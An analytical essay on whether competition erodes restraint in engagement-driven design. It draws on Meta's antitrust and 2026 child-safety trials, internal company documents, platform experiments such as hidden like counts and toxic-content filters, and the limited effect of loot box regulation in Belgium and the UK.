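Boasberg ruled that Meta had no monopoly. In the legal sense, a monopolist can profitably raise prices or worsen its product, even if it loses some customers. Because Facebook and Instagram are free, he asked whether a single owner of both would profit from making them about 5% worse, for instance by adding advertisements. He concluded that it would not, because too many users would spend their time on TikTok and YouTube instead.

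The evidence that cleared Meta supports one step in the argument that competition erodes restraint. If Meta loses users when it makes Instagram worse, it may also lose them when it makes Instagram less absorbing. But the legal test concerns changes that users dislike, and users might prefer a calmer feed on reflection and still use it less. Boasberg treated Meta's spending on Reels as a sign that competition was working, but he did not decide whether competition had made the apps more harmful.

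The FTC objected that heavy switching can be a sign of monopoly. If a monopolist has already made its product worse, people may switch to alternatives they would otherwise have ignored. Boasberg replied that advertisements, the FTC's main example of worse quality, had too small an effect to explain the switching. Facebook users who saw no advertisements spent only 7% more time on it, while those who took up TikTok spent 17–26% less. His reply does not cover addictive design, which Scott Morton and Dinielli also counted as a loss of quality.

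Meta also had a legal reason to exaggerate the threat. When Mosseri gave the court figures on TikTok's impact, The Information, a technology news site, noted that they supported Meta's claim to have many competitors. But not all the evidence came from Meta. TikTok's own staff described Reels as a "competitive response" meant to win back young adults' time, and YouTube found that people who found TikTok offline in January 2025 went mostly to Facebook and Instagram. Meta's spending of billions of dollars is also more convincing than its executives' testimony, because it was a real cost to the company.

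Boasberg accepted that Facebook, Instagram and Snapchat might have formed a separate market as late as 2020. If so, Scott Morton and Dinielli may have been right about Meta's market power when they wrote, and competition increased afterwards. Their theory would predict that this made design less addictive, but Meta made recommended video the main part of Facebook and Instagram.

### Testimony about rivals and profit

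Three of the 2026 trials produced evidence about Meta's motives. A young woman's case reached a jury in Los Angeles early in the year. Tennessee's case began in Nashville on 27 July, and four other states began theirs in Oakland, California, on 18 August. Both state cases ended in settlements (Hall, 2026, *Internal Meta documents were at the center of Tennessee's historic social media*; Ortutay, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*). The Oakland case settled before Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, could testify.

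Arturo Béjar made the clearest claim in Nashville that competition had eroded Meta's restraint. He worked on safety at Facebook from 2009 to 2015 and consulted for Instagram's well-being team from 2019 to 2021, a period that included the launch of Reels. According to *Competitive pressure on Meta sidelined addiction concerns, Tenn. jury hears* (Swift, 2026), he testified that competition from TikTok and Snapchat led Meta to put Reels first and to avoid researching how features such as infinite scroll affected young users. If he is right, competition influenced what Meta studied as well as what it built, and not studying a feature's harms gave the company less reason to hold it back.

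His testimony is one former insider's interpretation of his superiors' motives. Swift (2026) reported in *Former Meta executive wraps crucial testimony in Tennessee addictive design trial* that Meta's lawyer questioned the witness's motives for becoming a whistleblower.

In Oakland three weeks later, Béjar instead emphasized a company culture that he said Zuckerberg had created and that made it "practically impossible" to deliver features that addressed well-being, according to NPR's *Whistleblower Arturo Béjar leads testimony in landmark trial against Meta* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that he accused Meta of consistently putting profits ahead of safety. The two accounts are compatible, since rivals could create the pressure and the culture could determine how Meta responded to it. But Béjar said Zuckerberg had the power to change the culture. If so, Meta could have shown more restraint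 even with TikTok in the market, much like the rich companies in Shleifer's argument. Under cross-examination, Béjar agreed that his well-qualified colleagues had not solved any of the safety problems they worked on, which supported Meta's point that the problems are hard.

*Kid safety trial hears Instagram chief’s frustration over safety feature* (Ortutay, 2026) reports testimony from another former employee, George Volichenko, that Instagram refused to turn on break reminders by default for younger teenagers because the "tradeoff to core metrics was not desirable". Those metrics measure how long and how often people use Meta's products. A company might protect them because it fears a rival or because more use brings in more advertising revenue, and it is unclear from Volichenko's remark which reason applied.

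Meta's executives denied that they designed Instagram to maximise time. Tessa Lyons, its vice president of product, told the Nashville jury that the algorithm is meant to provide value. She said that Instagram shows fewer advertisements as a session goes on and earns less from each (MLex, 2026). She added that only about 2% of Meta's revenue comes from teenagers. Law360's *Instagram Algorithm Czar Tells Jury Safety Helps Profits* summarised the company's position that protecting children also protects profit.

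Lyons's explanation weakens Meta's motive for long sessions but does not remove it, because Meta can still earn something from the thirtieth minute, even if it earns less than from the first. The explanation also implies that Meta has a reason to want frequent visits, which notifications encourage. The 2% figure covers only what teenagers bring in now, not what they will be worth as adults, when advertisers pay more to reach them.

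The lawyers' incentives also affected how much the trials revealed about competition, because neither side had much to gain from presenting Meta as a company under competitive pressure. The states wanted to show that Meta was to blame, and the headline of Ruwitch (2026), *'Profits won.' The child safety trial against Meta kicks off*, comes from their profit-centred case. Meta had stressed TikTok's threat in the antitrust case, but arguing in these trials that TikTok had forced its decisions would have meant admitting that it chose engagement over safety.

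### Documents from inside the companies

In a document from the Los Angeles trial, Mosseri credited Reels with raising time spent to record levels, according to KVIA, a Texas television station. He also wrote that his personal "stretch goal" was to put Instagram on course to overtake TikTok in time spent. Zuckerberg testified that Instagram used to have goals for time spent but now focuses on "utility and value".

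In a 2023 chat that the Nashville jury saw, Meta researcher Thomas Wynter wrote that the algorithm was "absolutely tuned to maximize engagement" for teenagers as much as for everyone else, MLex (2026) reported. Lyons's denial does not quite contradict him, because it concerned time spent, and engagement can also include likes, messages and return visits. Wynter, an internal critic of Meta's legal strategy, also testified that Meta had made surprising progress against harmful content in 2024.

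The Oakland documents reveal more about legal risk than about rivals. In July 2023, members of Instagram's teen well-being team complained in a chat that lawyers were deleting findings from the team's slides for Mosseri, including that teenagers saw eating-disorder content at 2.5 times the adult rate. According to MLex (2026), one employee said the aim was to "avoid more facebook files", a reference to the 2021 leak of internal research. Mosseri testified that he had not known about this and had never encouraged people to tell him less. Francesco Fogu, Instagram's director of product design, said his team had moved the deleted findings to later slides. He also said the meeting led to Teen Accounts, the stricter default settings that Instagram introduced in 2024.

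This chat supports Béjar's broader claim that Meta avoided learning about harm, but not his explanation, since the employees mentioned lawsuits and leaks rather than TikTok. According to other Oakland documents, Instagram kept safety tools optional to limit harm to its "ecosystem", probably meaning overall use of the app. Meta's lawyer responded with a 2023 email in which the well-being team discussed doing more than other companies and leading the industry on teen protection. Meta does not seem to have assumed it could only match its rivals.

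Several documents predate TikTok's arrival in the US. The Next Web's *Tennessee tells jury Meta knew Instagram harmed teens and stayed silent* reports that Tennessee built its opening statement around one from 2017, in which Meta staff described features such as notifications and infinite scroll as "inherently at odds with well-being". Meta's lawyer told jurors that the company did this kind of research to find problems and fix them. Briefly's *Zuckerberg testifies in landmark social media addiction trial*, a short digest of other outlets' reporting, mentions a 2015 email in which Zuckerberg aimed to increase users' time by 12% the following year.

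More documents appear in The Tech Oversight Project's summary of unsealed exhibits, *Tech Oversight Report* (2026). The group campaigns for stricter regulation of technology companies and chose which lines to quote, often from heavily redacted files, so its summary is weaker evidence than a document that Meta's witnesses had to answer questions about in court. According to a 2016 email, Zuckerberg had made teenagers the company's top priority for the first half of 2017. Slides from September 2018 put the lifetime value of a 13-year-old user at roughly $270, and research from that November found that younger users were more likely to stay. These findings help explain why Meta would pursue teenagers, who currently bring in only 2% of its revenue.

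The same list includes files from YouTube and TikTok. In February 2018, YouTube staff concluded that autoplay might be disrupting sleep and that limiting it at night could help. Five years later, a YouTube email described Shorts as "our big thing for teen appeal". A 2021 TikTok document described compulsive use of the app as "rampant" and said the main thing deterring people from using TikTok was their belief that it was addictive. Some people seem to avoid apps they consider addictive, as Ichihashi and Kim assume, but too few to stop TikTok's growth.

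### Did competition cause the change?

Reels very probably increased the time people spent on Instagram, although it partly replaced other uses of the app. When Meta gave Reels to some users and withheld it from others, those who had it spent less time on their main feed and slightly less on Stories, the posts that disappear after a day.

The evidence of harm is weaker. Parker Huston, a child psychologist whom Tennessee paid about $40,000, testified that infinite scroll, autoplay and notifications contribute to behaviour resembling addiction. He attributed the conditions of 15–20% of his teenage patients to social media use. He also said there was not enough research to conclude that any one of these features alone harms teenagers' mental health. MLex (2026) reported Lyons's recollection that a "low single digits" percentage of teenagers have a problem with Instagram serious enough to affect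 their lives. Even 2% would be many teenagers on an app of that size, but the figure covers all of Instagram and does not measure what Reels added.

The evidence is strong that users moved to a rival and that Meta then changed its products, but it is less clear that Meta gave up any restraint in doing so. Meta may have kept to the older, friend-based feeds for reasons other than concern for users, since Boasberg's account gives other reasons, including slower mobile networks and less capable algorithms. A company that adopts a new technology after a rival proves its appeal has not necessarily abandoned a principle. If Meta avoided research, as Béjar said, that fits the definition of competitive erosion better, because concern for users would have been the reason to do the research.

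It is harder to say whether Meta would have acted differently without rivals. The 2015 email and the 2017 document show that Meta was already seeking more of people's time, with features its own staff considered harmful, before TikTok was a threat. TikTok therefore cannot have caused those choices, which one would expect from a company that earns more when people use its products more.

But Meta had other rivals before TikTok. Snapchat was already popular with teenagers in 2016, and Musical.ly, the app that became TikTok, also had young American users. The documents from those years show that Meta pursued teenagers without pressure from TikTok, but not that it would have done so without any competitor. Witnesses may also have confused the order of events. Dinzeo (2026), in *Meta chased young users to fuel growth*, described Facebook as having already lost a generation of teenagers to TikTok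 in 2018. TikTok launched in the US that year, and Meta's own figures don't show large losses to it until much later.

Reels is the strongest evidence that competition affected Meta's product design. Meta launched it after losing users to TikTok, spent billions on it and accepted lower advertising revenue in the short term. If recommended short video had been an easy way to earn more from existing users, Meta would have had good reason to build it as soon as the technology allowed. By contrast, Meta had infinite scroll and notifications before TikTok arrived and has kept them since. Competition probably made Meta adopt short video faster and more completely, but its desire for more advertising revenue is enough to explain much of the rest of its engaging design.

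India provides a partial check, because its ban removed TikTok but left Meta's business model in place. Instagram offered Reels there too. This is consistent with a profit motive, but Meta still faced competition from YouTube Shorts and had little reason to design a separate Instagram for one country. Although Indian users lost the app that started the trend, they went on to spend far more time on Instagram, which offered the same kind of feed.

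## What happened when social platforms held back

TikTok's growth shows how much Meta can lose to a rival's feature. A platform can also lose by weakening one of its own features, and it can measure that loss in advance by making the change for a random group of users and comparing them with everyone else. Rivals keep their features during such a test, so the result is roughly what a company would lose by holding back alone. Leaks, lawsuits and industry papers have made some of these results public, and academics have run similar experiments without the platforms' help.

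### Hidden like counts on Instagram

Instagram shows how many people have liked each post. According to a lawsuit by the Commonwealth of Massachusetts (2023), Meta's researchers found that teenagers often compared these counts and felt bad when other people's posts did better. In 2019 Instagram tested hiding the counts from everyone except the person who posted, a change known internally as Project Daisy. A milder version left the counts visible on posts from accounts with many followers.

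The results are in documents that the whistleblower Frances Haugen took from the company. *Case Study on Online Youth Harms* (2023), a draft discussion paper from Harvard, reproduces the results with their margins of error.

| Change when likes were hidden | All users | Teenagers |
|---|---|---|
| People using Instagram each day | −0.09% (±0.07) | +0.02% (±0.16) |
| Time spent | −0.29% (±0.24) | −0.19% (±0.49) |
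| Likes | −1.2% (±0.3) | −1.0% (±0.4) |
| Comments | −2.1% (±0.7) | −2.7% (±1.0) |

For someone who spends half an hour a day on Instagram, a 0.29% reduction is about five seconds a day. The effect on teenagers' time was too small to distinguish from zero. Revenue fell by 1.0%, give or take 0.9 points. People saw about as many ads as before but clicked on 0.9% fewer, so the drop in clicks probably caused most of the revenue loss.

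Hiding likes on Instagram did not noticeably improve young users' mood. After seven weeks, users without like counts gave an average rating of 3.51 for how good they felt when looking at their feed, compared with 3.52 for users who still had the counts. Those without counts compared likes less often (2.44 against 2.64) and cared slightly less about how many they received. They were also more likely to think the change would make Instagram better for them, although they found it harder to tell which posts were popular. UNSW Business School's *Why social media platforms thrive (despite making users worse off)* mentions other research in which hiding likes reduced loneliness and negative feelings, so the evidence on mood is mixed.

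Meta's researchers tentatively recommended launching hidden like counts on Instagram in March 2020, calling it "a judgment call". They advised against it on Facebook, where likes worried people less. The Instagram launch did not happen, and a later document gave the options of adjusting the feature and launching it or blocking it for missing commercial targets, including revenue. In May 2021 Instagram released it as a setting that users had to switch on. The company said that some people benefited from hidden counts and others found them annoying.

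The Commonwealth of Massachusetts disputes that explanation. It quotes internal messages about "non-trivial revenue impacts" and an August 2021 document showing that 0.72% of people hid like counts when they had to switch the setting on, while 35% kept them hidden when it was on by default, almost 50 times the share. If the revenue loss were proportional to the number of people with hidden counts, hiding them by default would have cost Instagram about 0.35% of revenue, and the optional version less than 0.01%.

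The same document gives some support to Instagram's explanation, because when Instagram hid the counts, 65% of people turned them back on. But hiding the counts by default would also have suited these people, since they could have restored the counts by changing one setting.

Competition does not seem to have been the deciding factor. Fewer than one user in a thousand stopped opening the app on a given day, and the reasons quoted in the lawsuit are revenue, time spent and long-term retention. A company without rivals would also care about the first two. Retention might mean keeping people from leaving for competitors, but it could equally mean keeping them from giving up social media.

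The lawsuit describes another case in which Meta did reverse a restriction. The company had temporarily banned camera filters that imitate cosmetic surgery, and in late 2019 its head of product design proposed making the ban permanent. Staff consulted 21 outside experts, who were generally concerned about the filters, especially for girls. Mark Zuckerberg rejected the proposal in April 2020, saying there was clear demand for the filters and he had seen no data showing harm. Demand could mean that users would go elsewhere for the filters, but the quoted messages do not mention a rival.

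### Reminders for teenagers to take a break

In 2021 Instagram introduced Take a Break, a message suggesting that users pause after a fixed period in the app. Teenagers had to switch it on, and uptake was 1.8% at one point, according to an internal document shown at the Oakland trial. Adam Mosseri testified in August 2026 that the reminders "helped, but not nearly as much as we hoped" and that he wished Instagram had fixed the problem sooner (Michigan Public, *Instagram head Adam Mosseri testifies in defense of Meta*, 2026).

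When the feature came out, Mosseri had written in a blog post that more than 90% of its users kept it on. Both figures can be true, because the lower one counts all teenagers and the 90% counts only those who had tried the feature. Parents who read the post could not have known how few teenagers had tried it, and Mosseri confirmed in court that Meta had never published the lower figure.

Instagram switched the reminders on for all teen accounts in late 2024. Mosseri said this made the earlier uptake "entirely moot", but a lawyer for Colorado noted that the change came after the states had sued in 2023. The timing suggests that Instagram acted more because of legal pressure than because competition had changed, since TikTok was still growing. The timing also fits George Volichenko's testimony about Instagram's earlier refusal to turn the reminders on by default.

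Turning the reminder on by default shows it to every teenager, but they can dismiss it, which they could not do with a compulsory limit. Neither the 1.8% figure nor the later default shows how much less time teenagers spent on Instagram, which is needed to judge the cost to the company.

Some reminders even increase use. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a large short-video platform that showed a random group of users clips of celebrities telling them to go to sleep. The platform promoted the clips between 1 and 5 a.m. During the campaign week, late-night use rose 14.75% and total use rose 2.18%, and use stayed higher for several weeks after the clips stopped.

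Luo and colleagues attribute this to the platform's recommendation algorithm. Some users liked celebrity videos more than the algorithm had predicted, so it recommended more of them. A plain message outside the video feed would probably not have this effect. Still, a platform can gain viewing time from a campaign against late-night use while describing it as concern for users. Such a campaign is not design restraint, because the platform gives nothing up.

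### Hiding toxic posts

Academics can test forms of restraint that platforms have not tried. For *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) recruited 742 people in the US in July 2022, mostly through Twitter ads, and had them install a browser extension. The extension recorded everyone's activity for two weeks. Then, for six weeks, it hid toxic posts and comments on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube from about half of them without telling them.

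The extension used software that predicts how many people out of ten would call a text toxic, meaning rude or disrespectful enough that it might make someone leave a discussion. The extension hid anything predicted at three or more. This removed about 7% of what people would have seen and lowered the average toxicity of their feeds by 73%.

People then spent 9.2% less time on Facebook, or 1.3 minutes a day, and 6.8% less on YouTube. The change in time on Twitter was too small to distinguish from zero. Participants saw 27% fewer advertisements on Facebook and 6% fewer on Twitter. On Facebook that was 2.3 fewer advertisements a day, worth about 1.5 cents per person at 2022 prices of $6.72 per thousand, or about $5.60 a year if the loss continued at the same rate. These figures cover only desktop browsers, and the participants were unusually heavy desktop users.

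People can spend more time on a feed with toxic posts without liking those posts. In a separate survey experiment with 4,120 participants, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues found that people who saw more toxic posts were 18% more likely to open the comments. But there were signs that they wanted more money to read further hateful posts than neutral ones. Posts that merely contained swearing did not have this effect, and participants found them more entertaining than similar posts without swearing.

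The benefit to readers is also in doubt. *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar filter on Facebook, X and Reddit with 664 people. After six weeks, symptoms of anxiety and depression were 0.15 standard deviations worse among those with the filter, a small to moderate effect, and the share with at least moderate symptoms rose by about 12 percentage points. They also felt lonelier. Hiding the same proportion of posts at random in another group did not change symptoms, so the cause was probably the missing toxic posts and not the disruption to people's feeds.

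One explanation is that many toxic posts come from friends or political allies, so hiding them cuts people off from what those around them are discussing. The people these posts insult may still be better off when fewer people see them, but the study did not measure that. A platform that hid these posts would therefore accept a clear disadvantage in return for a benefit that its own readers might not feel.

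### Use that fell and then recovered

Some restraint may benefit a platform in the long run. Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, collected examples at a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. In one example, Facebook sent some users only relevant notifications. These users at first spent less time on Facebook than a comparison group, but after a year they spent more.

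YouTube had a similar experience when it lowered the ranking of videos it classed as "trashy" or "tabloid-style". Watch time was 0.5% lower after three weeks, but after three months it was higher than in a group without the change.

Facebook also ran the reverse experiment, switching off some of its quality filters, including those against clickbait and sites built mainly to show advertisements, for a random group of users. After a month, the group was seeing about 0.4% more posts than other users, but after two years it was less active.

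Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) offer a possible explanation in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*. In their model, as in Ichihashi and Kim's, people decide carefully whether to visit a platform but often stay on impulse. Suppose someone wants to see ten posts on average, each worth 1.5 to them, and the time each post takes would be worth 1 if spent elsewhere. Once they have seen enough, each further post has some chance of getting them to view another.

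| Chance that a post pulls them on | Average posts per visit | Net benefit of a visit |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 11 | 15 − 11 = 4 |
| 80% | 14 | 15 − 14 = 1 |
| 90% | 19 | 15 − 19 = −4 |

Raising the pull from 50% to 80% lengthens visits, which looks like success in a short test. At 90% the person would see 19 posts per visit, but realises visits are no longer worthwhile and quits. A platform that reduces the pull therefore loses some viewing immediately and only later gains from keeping people who would otherwise have quit.

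Most participants in the workshop thought that effects rarely change direction over time, and they agreed that published work overstates such cases because they make interesting stories. Sigerson and colleagues cite a review of 200 Netflix experiments in which two months of data would have led to the same decision as two weeks of data 95% of the time. That review could not have detected a reversal that took a year, as Facebook's did. Few platforms run tests that long, so nobody knows how many similar reversals they have missed.

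Some engagement losses do last. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024), which came from an earlier workshop of the same kind, reports that in long-running tests of chronological feeds, people spent less time on the platform and were less likely to return, and that these effects lasted for months or years. A chronological feed shows the newest posts first, which removes the algorithm's good choices along with its bad ones. The changes after which engagement recovered were narrower and mostly removed things people had little reason to want.

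A platform can also send fewer notifications without showing restraint. According to Meta (2022), Instagram ranks notifications by how much difference it expects each one to make, which it learned to predict by randomly sending some and dropping others. Such a system drops the least effective notifications first, so it could keep the ones most likely to bring a teenager back to the app at midnight.

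### Students who would leave TikTok only together

The effect on use is a poor guide to what users want if many of them stay only because others do. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) tested this in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, with more than 1,000 US college students in summer 2023. They asked TikTok and Instagram users how much they would need to be paid to deactivate their account for four weeks.

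Each student accepted or refused a series of offers until their answers narrowed their minimum payment to a $20 range. A computer would then draw a random payment, and a student selected for the study would deactivate and receive that payment if it was above their minimum. Since students' answers could not raise the payment, they had no reason to exaggerate. The economists then asked about two other situations, in which most students at the same university would also leave.

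| Average value placed on four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment needed to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment needed if other students were also asked to leave | $39 | $37 |
| Amount they would pay for everyone to leave, including themselves | $24 | $6 |

We can compare the first and last rows by setting the value of a world without TikTok at $0. The average user's current situation is then worth −$24, since they would pay $24 to live in that world. They would need to be paid $55 to leave TikTok on their own, so being the only one off it must be worth −$79. They stay because leaving on their own would make them worse off, even though they would prefer a world without TikTok. The most common reason users gave for staying was fear of missing out.

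These are averages; 40% of TikTok users and 54% of Instagram users would have paid nothing to have everyone leave. *Product market traps in social media* (2026), a summary by the same economists, reports that the average payment for shutting down TikTok rises from $24 to $43 when students who don't use it are included.

The economists promised to carry out the larger shutdown only if they could recruit two-thirds of the students at a university. Instagram users put the chance of that at about 45% on average, so their answers were not purely hypothetical. As a check, the economists ran the same procedure with map apps, which students did not want switched off for everyone. The main weakness is that only 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users were willing to take part, and those who refused probably valued the apps more. Even so, 39% of the Instagram users who refused said they would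 prefer a world without Instagram.

The students face much the same dilemma as the two video companies with autoplay, but theirs can exist with only one platform and no competition between companies. It also means that users may stay on a platform they dislike, which weakens one of the pressures that could make restraint worthwhile for a company.

Visible likes may make this trap worse. According to UNSW Business School, the economists Akerlof, Holden and Thornton find that when a platform makes people care more about how they compare with others, the network tends to grow even as it harms its members. People lose more by staying away as more people compete for status on it. If they are right, Instagram's test may have understated the effect of hiding likes, because people in the test still had friends who could see the counts. Hiding them for everyone could have reduced that competition,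 which might have been better for users and worse for Instagram.

### How much restraint cost, and where the time went

In the platforms' own tests that reported figures, a single act of restraint reduced use by half a percent or less, and hiding likes reduced revenue by about 1%. The toxic-content experiment found much larger losses, but it tested a stricter intervention on a small group of heavy desktop users.

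Small losses in use can still discourage a company from holding back, because they add up over many decisions. If it accepted 20 changes that each reduced use by 0.5%, total use would fall by nearly 10%. Large platforms run more than 10,000 experiments a year, so a platform that rejected every change that reduced use would gradually lose much of its restraint, even if no single decision mattered much. It might reject those changes whether or not it had rivals.

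Only the toxic-content experiment measured where the lost time went. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues tracked 38 websites that the extension did not filter, and people with the filter spent 1.8 more minutes a day on them, an increase of 22%. Most of the extra time went to other social media such as Reddit. People had cut their use of Facebook, YouTube and Twitter by about 2.3 minutes a day in total, so the increase elsewhere offset roughly 80% of the decrease. This figure is approximate because each of the estimates is uncertain, and use of Twitter may not have fallen at all. More of the time might have moved elsewhere if only one platform had filtered its posts, since people could then have switched to the other two.

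Rivals seem to have gained most of the time that the platforms lost by filtering, but this did not undo the filter's effect. Participants still spent about three-quarters of an hour a day on the three filtered platforms, where they saw far fewer toxic posts, and less than two extra minutes a day on sites without the filter.

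## Loot boxes under a weak ban and an industry code

Many video games depend on players who keep paying, and some encourage spending with loot boxes, which are randomised rewards. A paid loot box is one that players buy with real money, directly or through the game's own currency.

Belgium tried to restrict paid loot boxes through its gambling law, while the UK asked the games industry to write its own code. Some companies complied and many did not, so both cases provide evidence of what happens to companies that follow a rule when their rivals ignore it.

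### How a paid loot box earns money

Suppose a game sells boxes for £2, and each has a 1% chance of containing a rare costume. Players who keep buying until they get the costume need 100 boxes on average, which cost £200. About 37% of players still won't have it after 100 boxes (0.99^100), and 13% won't have it after 200. Few people would pay £200 for the costume outright, but here they decide whether to spend only £2 at a time. Players usually pay in gems or coins that they bought earlier, which makes it harder to keep track of the total.

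Researchers for the charity GambleAware interviewed regular buyers of loot boxes across the UK. Some bought them to play better or look better, while others wanted status or feared missing out on what their friends were doing. They often gave the same reasons for buying items at a fixed price, but they usually found winning an item more exciting than buying it.

James Close and colleagues estimated in 2021 that about 5% of loot box buyers accounted for roughly half of the revenue. At those proportions, the average buyer in that group would spend 19 times as much as the average buyer outside it. The estimates are approximate because they rely on what players said they spent. Close also told GambleAware that problem gamblers and young people contribute a disproportionate share of the revenue.

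This concentration makes restraint expensive. A monthly spending limit might never affect 95% of buyers, but if it halved what the other 5% spent, the company would lose a quarter of its loot box revenue.

Competition can make the loss worse, because many mobile games are free and their developers find players through advertising. Suppose a game with loot boxes earns £3 from each new player and a similar game without them earns £2. If advertising costs £2.50 for each new player, only the first game's developer can afford it. Players who would have preferred the second game may never hear of it. Unlike the users in Ichihashi and Kim's model, these players end up with the more profitable product even if they don't find it more tempting.

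### The link with problem gambling

People who spend more on loot boxes tend to have more severe gambling problems. The University of York describes a study of more than 7,000 gamers in which problem gambling was more closely linked to loot box spending than to alcohol dependence or major drug problems. Later studies, including one of adolescents, found the same link.

The correlation has more than one possible explanation. Loot boxes may lead players into gambling, or people who already have a gambling problem may use loot boxes as another way to gamble. A third factor, such as impulsiveness, could also cause both. In 2022, the UK's *Government response to the call for evidence on loot boxes* concluded that loot boxes were associated with harm but that the evidence did not show they caused it.

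The effect of restraint depends on the direction of causation. If loot boxes lead people into gambling, removing them would prevent some gambling problems. If problem gamblers seek out loot boxes, removing them would not cure anyone, but games companies would stop profiting from the problem. In either case, a correlation is weak evidence of how many buyers come to harm.

### Who obeyed Belgium's ban

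In 2018 Belgium's gambling regulator, the Gaming Commission, decided that paid loot boxes were games of chance, which a 1999 law prohibits companies from offering without a licence. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), the Commission ordered companies to remove or change their loot boxes and threatened criminal penalties.

Several large companies complied with Belgium's loot box ban. MCV's *Belgium isn’t enforcing loot box ban, claims research study* reports that Nintendo, EA, Valve and Psyonix stopped selling loot boxes there, and that Activision Blizzard held back a new game that relied on them.

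Leon Xiao's *Breaking Ban* (2023) found that 82 of the 100 highest-grossing iPhone games in Belgium still sold random rewards for real money in mid-2022, despite the ban. Among games rated suitable for players aged 12 and over, the share was 80.2%. In the UK, which has no ban, Xiao found that 83 of the top 100 games sold them in January 2024.

The Belgian study was a registered report, which means reviewers approved the hypotheses and method before Xiao collected any data. This stops a researcher from choosing a hypothesis to fit the results. It also made the ban's failure easier to see, because Xiao had committed to testing whether the number of games with loot boxes was zero. In the editor's summary of the peer review, *Loot boxes remain prevalent in Belgium despite their “ban”*, Karhulahti (2022) notes that none of the three hypotheses about how common loot boxes would be was correct.

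Registration does not settle what counts as a loot box. In one game, players could buy a season pass that let them earn energy, which opened random boxes. Xiao counted this as a sale, but Karhulahti doubted that it was. Xiao also counted simulated casino games, which pay out no money and had been left out of some earlier studies. The Gaming Commission confirmed that these games are gambling under Belgian law, so including them in a test of the ban was reasonable, but it makes comparisons with those studies less reliable.

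Karhulahti also questioned whether a single count in 2022 could show that the ban had failed. An unenforced law can change behaviour over time. Finland has required cyclists to wear helmets since 2003 without fining those who don't, and helmet use has slowly risen from 35% to 60%. In Belgium, some well-known publishers changed their behaviour immediately, although four years later most of the top games still did not comply with the ban.

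### Did other games take the place of those that left?

Xiao argues that an unenforced ban lets illegal games replace those that more responsible companies have withdrawn. This would be a clear case of diversion from careful companies to careless ones, but the study did not measure it.

Xiao recorded which games were in the top 100 and whether they sold loot boxes. A game can rise in such a ranking without gaining players. If the top three games left Belgium and all their players gave up gaming, the fourth game would become the first with the same revenue as before.

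One of the study's reviewers made this objection, noting that Nintendo's fans might not play anything else. Xiao assumed that Belgians spent as much on games after the ban as before it, and the reviewer asked for more emphasis on that assumption. Some players probably did switch, as the reviewer accepted, but nobody knows how many. To find out, researchers would need to compare how the remaining games' revenue changed in Belgium and in similar countries after the withdrawals, much as John List compared Instagram use in India and elsewhere after the TikTok ban.

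For the same reason, the 82% figure could understate the ban's success. If ten games with loot boxes left Belgium, ten others would take their places in the top 100. If eight of those also had loot boxes, the share would fall by only two percentage points, even though players could no longer buy the ten that had left.

One game on the list appeared to block loot box purchases from Belgian internet addresses, yet it was still the 50th highest earner. Xiao thought dedicated players were getting round the block, for example by using software that makes a phone appear to be abroad. A reviewer suggested the block might be faulty, since it had failed at Brussels airport when no such software was in use. If Xiao is right, a national ban is least likely to protect the heaviest spenders.

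The companies that withdrew from Belgium seem to have stayed out even though others remained. Theriault (2026), in *Some Pokemon And Nintendo Mobile Games Have Age Rating Raised In Europe*, reports that Nintendo's Fire Emblem Heroes had left the Belgian app store, and that Pokémon Masters EX and Pokémon TCG Pocket were never released there. TCG Pocket, a card game with random packs, came out in 2024, two years after Xiao showed that most competitors were ignoring the ban with little consequence.

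Nintendo's restraint in Belgium is weak evidence against competitive erosion. Belgium is a small market, so a global publisher gives up little by staying out, and a famous company is an obvious target for prosecutors. Nintendo also kept selling random rewards in other countries, which suggests that it was responding to the law rather than objecting to loot boxes in general.

### Belgian enforcement and the case against Apple

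Publicity brought about some of the compliance that prosecution had not. Belgium's justice minister accepted Xiao's results in August 2022, soon after they appeared in the press. Xiao's *The Belgian 'ban' on loot boxes did NOT work* lists two products whose companies then took steps to comply, Empires & Puzzles in August and Roblox in September.

The Gaming Commission began to doubt the ban. In September 2022 it described a general ban as "difficult to enforce" and suggested allowing some loot boxes under set conditions. By December 2024 it had concluded that a ban was not desirable, though players still needed some protection. Meanwhile, companies were widely advertising games with illegal loot boxes to Belgians on social media, an issue that reached the Flemish Parliament in March 2025. A company that obeyed the law therefore competed with others that could sell loot boxes and promote them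 openly.

A player of Top War: Battle Game then sought €67,813 in damages from Apple, which distributed the game, instead of from its developer, RiverGame, according to Vixio's *Belgium Loot-Box Ruling Could Be Bad News For Digital Platforms* (2025). In January 2025 the Enterprise Court of Antwerp held that Apple had broken Belgian gambling law by offering and promoting the game in its App Store, as Bird & Bird's *In-Game Loot Boxes* explains.

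The court did not decide whether Apple had to pay. EU law protects companies that merely host other people's material, so the court asked the EU's Court of Justice whether that protection covers gambling apps. MLex (2025) reports that one question was whether an app counts as "information". Apple's role is hard to call passive because it reviews apps before selling them and processes the payments. IMGL's *Liability of Apple and other app store owners for illegal lotteries* treats Apple's role as a central issue in the case.

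The court never answered the question because the parties settled. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Order of the President of the Court of 26 May 2025* (2025) records the case's removal from the court's register. The Antwerp judgment remains a warning to app stores, but it does not establish whether they must repay what players lose.

That answer could have mattered more than prosecuting any one developer. An app store can apply a rule to every game it sells, so a developer that complies need not worry about losing players to others on the same store. But Apple takes a commission on in-game purchases, so it also loses money when loot box sales fall. If it had to compensate players, it would have a reason to enforce the law anyway.

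### The UK industry's code

The UK government decided in 2022 not to treat loot boxes as gambling and asked the industry to improve protections itself. Ukie, the industry's trade body, published 11 principles on 18 July 2023 and gave companies a year to adopt them. The government supported the principles and invited independent researchers to check how well they worked.

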